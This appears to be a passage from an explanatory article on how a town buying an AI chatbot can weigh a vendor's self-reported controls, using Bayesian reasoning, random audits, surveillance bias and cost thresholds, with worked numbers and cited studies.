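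Dividing t by f gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a developer with the control is to say yes than one without it. The ratio is 1.6 when the false-yes rate is 60 per cent (0.95 ÷ 0.60) and 9.5 when it is 10 per cent. The town multiplies its starting odds by this ratio. With a ratio of 1.6, odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, become about 1.06, which is a probability of 51 per cent. If every developer says yes, the ratio is 1 and a yes leaves the odds unchanged.

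The value of a yes also depends on how common the control is.

| Developers with the control | After a yes, if the false-yes rate is 60% | After a yes, if it is 10% | If everyone says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 51% | 10% |
| 40% | 51% | 86% | 40% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% | 80% |

A yes answer about a rare control needs much more supporting evidence than a yes answer about a common one. A town that doesn't know how common the control is can try several estimates and see whether its decision changes.

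A no is far more informative than a yes. With the 60 per cent false-yes rate, 26 developers say no, and 24 of them (92 per cent) lack the control. The town can be this confident in a no because developers have little reason to deny a control they have.

### Measuring the errors with a random check

The town cannot learn these rates from C's form, and it cannot use the rates for defence contractors or app stores. Someone has to check a sample of AI developers. If a regulator picks 40 developers at random from those that said yes, watches each one try to cut off access, and 12 fail, the unsupported-yes share is 30 per cent.

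With only 40 checks, the true failure rate could easily be higher or lower than the one observed. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 18 to 45 per cent. The regulator would need roughly four times as many checks to halve the width of that interval. Even if all 40 had passed, the true failure rate could still be about 7 per cent, and if the regulator had checked only ten and all had passed, it could be about 26 per cent.

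If C resembles the developers in the sample, the town no longer needs the assumed rates. Thirty per cent of the sample's yes answers were wrong, so C's yes has about a 70 per cent chance of being right.

The false-yes rate is the share of developers without the control who claimed to have it. It differs from the share of yeses that are wrong, and the regulator can't work it out without knowing how many developers said no. Suppose 80 of 100 developers said yes and 30 per cent of those yeses are wrong, so 24 developers falsely claimed the control. If the 20 that said no all lack it, 44 developers lack it in total, and the false-yes rate is 24 out of 44, or 55 per cent. If only 50 had said yes, the same 30 per cent would mean 15 false claims among 65 developers without the control, a false-yes rate of 23 per cent.

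If C is unlike the developers in the sample, the town needs the false-yes rate. Suppose C is a small start-up, and only 20 per cent of such start-ups have the control. If all the start-ups with the control say yes, and 55 per cent of those without it also say yes, the chance that C has the control after saying yes is about 31 per cent instead of 70. The regulator should also check a few developers that answered no, to test the assumption that they lack the control.

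### Why checking only suspicious answers misleads

Regulators who check the developers whose forms look wrong will find more false answers per check, but they will learn little about how accurate the other developers' forms are.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measured the trade-off by simulating different ways of choosing 600 American tax returns a year from a set that had already been through random audits. Choosing the returns that a model rated most likely to understate tax uncovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million from choosing at random. It also wasted fewer audits, with 36.5 per cent finding less than $200 owing, compared with 53.1 per cent of random audits.

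A tax office that treated the suspicious returns as typical would overstate unpaid tax more than threefold. Even when the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the tax owed on unselected returns, their estimate of the average was off by about 16 per cent. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut that error to about 6 per cent and still uncovered $41.3 million. An AI regulator with 100 checks a year might want a larger random share, since ten random checks are too few to measure an error rate.

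A regulator that checks mainly suspicious forms will also overestimate how well it spots false answers. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example from cancer screening. Doctors scan 500 people, and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

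Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But if five in 40 people with normal scans have cancer, about 50 of the 400 do, and the scan detects only 57 per cent of cancers. A regulator that rarely checks ordinary-looking forms could similarly believe that it catches nine in ten false answers when it catches fewer than six.

The regulator can correct for this afterwards, as the example does, but the correction is unreliable when it is based on only a few cases. The corrected figure would be 77 per cent if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, and 87 per cent if they had found one. The only good remedy is to check more of the forms that look fine.

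### Ten good answers from one company

All ten of C's checkable answers are favourable, but they would count as ten separate pieces of evidence that C is careful only if they were independent. Suppose that 40 per cent of developers are careful, and that a careful developer answers each question favourably 95 per cent of the time and a careless one 60 per cent of the time. Each favourable answer then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the answers were independent, the town could multiply the ten ratios together to get about 99, which would raise the probability that C is careful from 40 per cent to more than 98 per cent.

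The answers are not independent if one salesperson ticked all ten boxes. In the extreme case, where each developer ticks either every box or none, the other nine answers add no information and the probability is 51 per cent.

A perfect form can be even weaker evidence than a single yes. Careful developers often have a gap somewhere, and with the rates above only about 60 per cent of them would give ten favourable answers. If half of all careless developers hand the form to someone who ticks everything, at least 50 per cent of careless developers would also return a perfect form. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1.2, which raises the probability that C is careful from 40 per cent to at most about 44 per cent.

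The town learns more from answers whose errors would have different causes. If a security engineer describes how to cut off access, an access log shows that someone did it in October, and another customer remembers the drill, one mistaken salesperson can't account for all three. The town should still ask where each source's information came from, because the customer may only be repeating what C's salesperson told it.

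### How an average can hide a fatal gap

A total score can mislead even when every answer is true. A chatbot with 19 of 20 controls would score 95 per cent, but if the missing control were the ability to cut off access, a town should not connect the chatbot to its records.

The Pentagon's rules for defence contractors combine a minimum score with minimum requirements. A contractor with security gaps can get a conditional pass if it scores at least 80 per cent of the 110 available points, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations. However, no gap may be worth more than one point, apart from a limited exception for encryption, and some requirements, including the one for a system security plan, must already be met.

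The scoring rules on eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, deduct one point for each gap that has only a limited or indirect effect on security. A contractor with 22 of these gaps could pass conditionally with 88 points, provided none was on the list of requirements that must be met, while a contractor that missed a single five-point requirement would fail with 105. After a conditional pass, contractors must close the remaining gaps within 180 days, according to DoD CIO.

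The town can do the same on a smaller scale by choosing two or three compulsory controls before it reads any forms. If it made all 20 compulsory, it might have no bidders left, or only bidders willing to tick everything.

### When candid developers look worse

Readers who distrust favourable answers can also wrongly penalise developers for unfavourable ones. This can make developers that look for faults and publish them seem worse than those that do neither, as Anthropic could have seemed beside Google in August 2026.

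Hospitals that look harder for complications also tend to record more of them. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, examined blood clots after surgery in nearly 955,000 patients at 2,786 American hospitals. For every 1,000 patients, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least often did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often but recorded more clots, so a patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate might well have avoided the better one.

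Dividing clots by scans could be just as unfair. The hospitals that scanned least would look about twice as bad as those that scanned most, but they may have scanned only patients with obvious symptoms. A buyer who compares AI developers by faults per attack has the same problem, because one developer may have tried only the attacks it expected to work. The fairest comparison comes from having the same outsider run the same tests on both products.

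More searching can also turn up faults that matter less. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review, reports that doctors found clots in 5.5 per cent of patients when they investigated only for clinical reasons, and in 20.7 per cent of one group they scanned twice a week. But routine scanning has not reduced the number of clots that reach the lungs, so some of the extra findings may have been harmless. The town should therefore ask how serious each admitted fault is as well as how many there are.

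A company can avoid an unflattering ranking by not taking part. For the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers and scored 13. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and Stability AI did not reply. The index shows low scores for xAI and Midjourney but no scores for Apple or Microsoft, which may make the two unscored companies look better by comparison.

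*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers who disclose how they use their models internally can earn more trust than those who disclose nothing. That will happen only if readers reward disclosure. The town can help by never scoring a blank answer above an honest "no", and by asking every bidder about any problem that one of them admits. A bidder with a good reason for secrecy can answer in private.

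Admitting that a chatbot leaks records does not fix or excuse the leak. Some developers may also admit to trivial faults to seem honest about serious ones.

### Choosing what to do

How sure the town needs to be of C's answer depends on what it would gain if the answer is right and lose if it is wrong. Suppose that connecting the chatbot to residents' records would save €50,000 if C can cut off access as it says, and would cost an average of €450,000 if it can't. The town should connect it only if the probability that C is right exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here is 450 ÷ 500, or 90 per cent. Given C's yes, that probability is about 70 per cent, which is too low.

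If the chatbot gave only general advice, with no access to records, a wrong answer might cost €5,000. The threshold would then be 9 per cent, and the town could accept C's word.

The town can use the same figures to work out how much a check is worth. Without one, it would not connect the chatbot and would save nothing. A check that settled the question would give it a 70 per cent chance of saving €50,000, an expected saving of €35,000, so it could sensibly pay up to that amount. One possible check, watching C's staff cut off access, might cost a day's wages.

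Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even their lightest audit of a frontier developer could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. One town could not justify that expense, but fifty towns in the same position could together justify spending up to €1.75 million. However, the lightest audit is better at catching mistakes than lies.

The town can choose among five responses:

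| Response | When to use it | Example from C's form |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A wrong answer would cost little and the town could easily undo the decision | The chatbot answers in Spanish |
| Ask again | The answer is blank or vague | Who tested the chatbot |
| Check a sample | A wrong answer would be costly, but a quick check could expose it | Cutting off access, plus three other answers chosen at random |
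| Require an audit | A wrong answer could do serious harm and only deep access would expose it | Who inside C can copy residents' records |
| Refuse | C fails an essential check, or won't allow one and has no good reason | C will not demonstrate how it cuts off access |

A refusal to allow a check is evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like those in other fields, draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without adequate justification, and that there be a fair way to settle disputes. For example, C might reasonably refuse to show the town another customer's records but could demonstrate the control on a test account.

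The town also has to decide how long to rely on a result. DoD's *NIST Requirement Notice* calls for an assessment of most defence contractors every three years, or at a different interval if a programme is especially critical or risky, or if something relevant to security changes. Even this schedule may be too slow. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer wants the certification programme to be more dynamic and less focused on assessments at a single point in time. A chatbot that C updates every month needs a new drill whenever an update affects its access to records.

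C agrees to a demonstration. Its engineer takes 35 minutes to cut off access instead of ten, because the only colleague with the password is at lunch. C's answer of "yes" was wrong, though C may have believed it. The town buys the chatbot without the connection to residents' records and offers to watch again once a second engineer has the password. Another bidder also answered "yes" but refused to give a demonstration. The town doesn't allow it the connection either, and doesn't rank it above C just because nobody has seen it fail.
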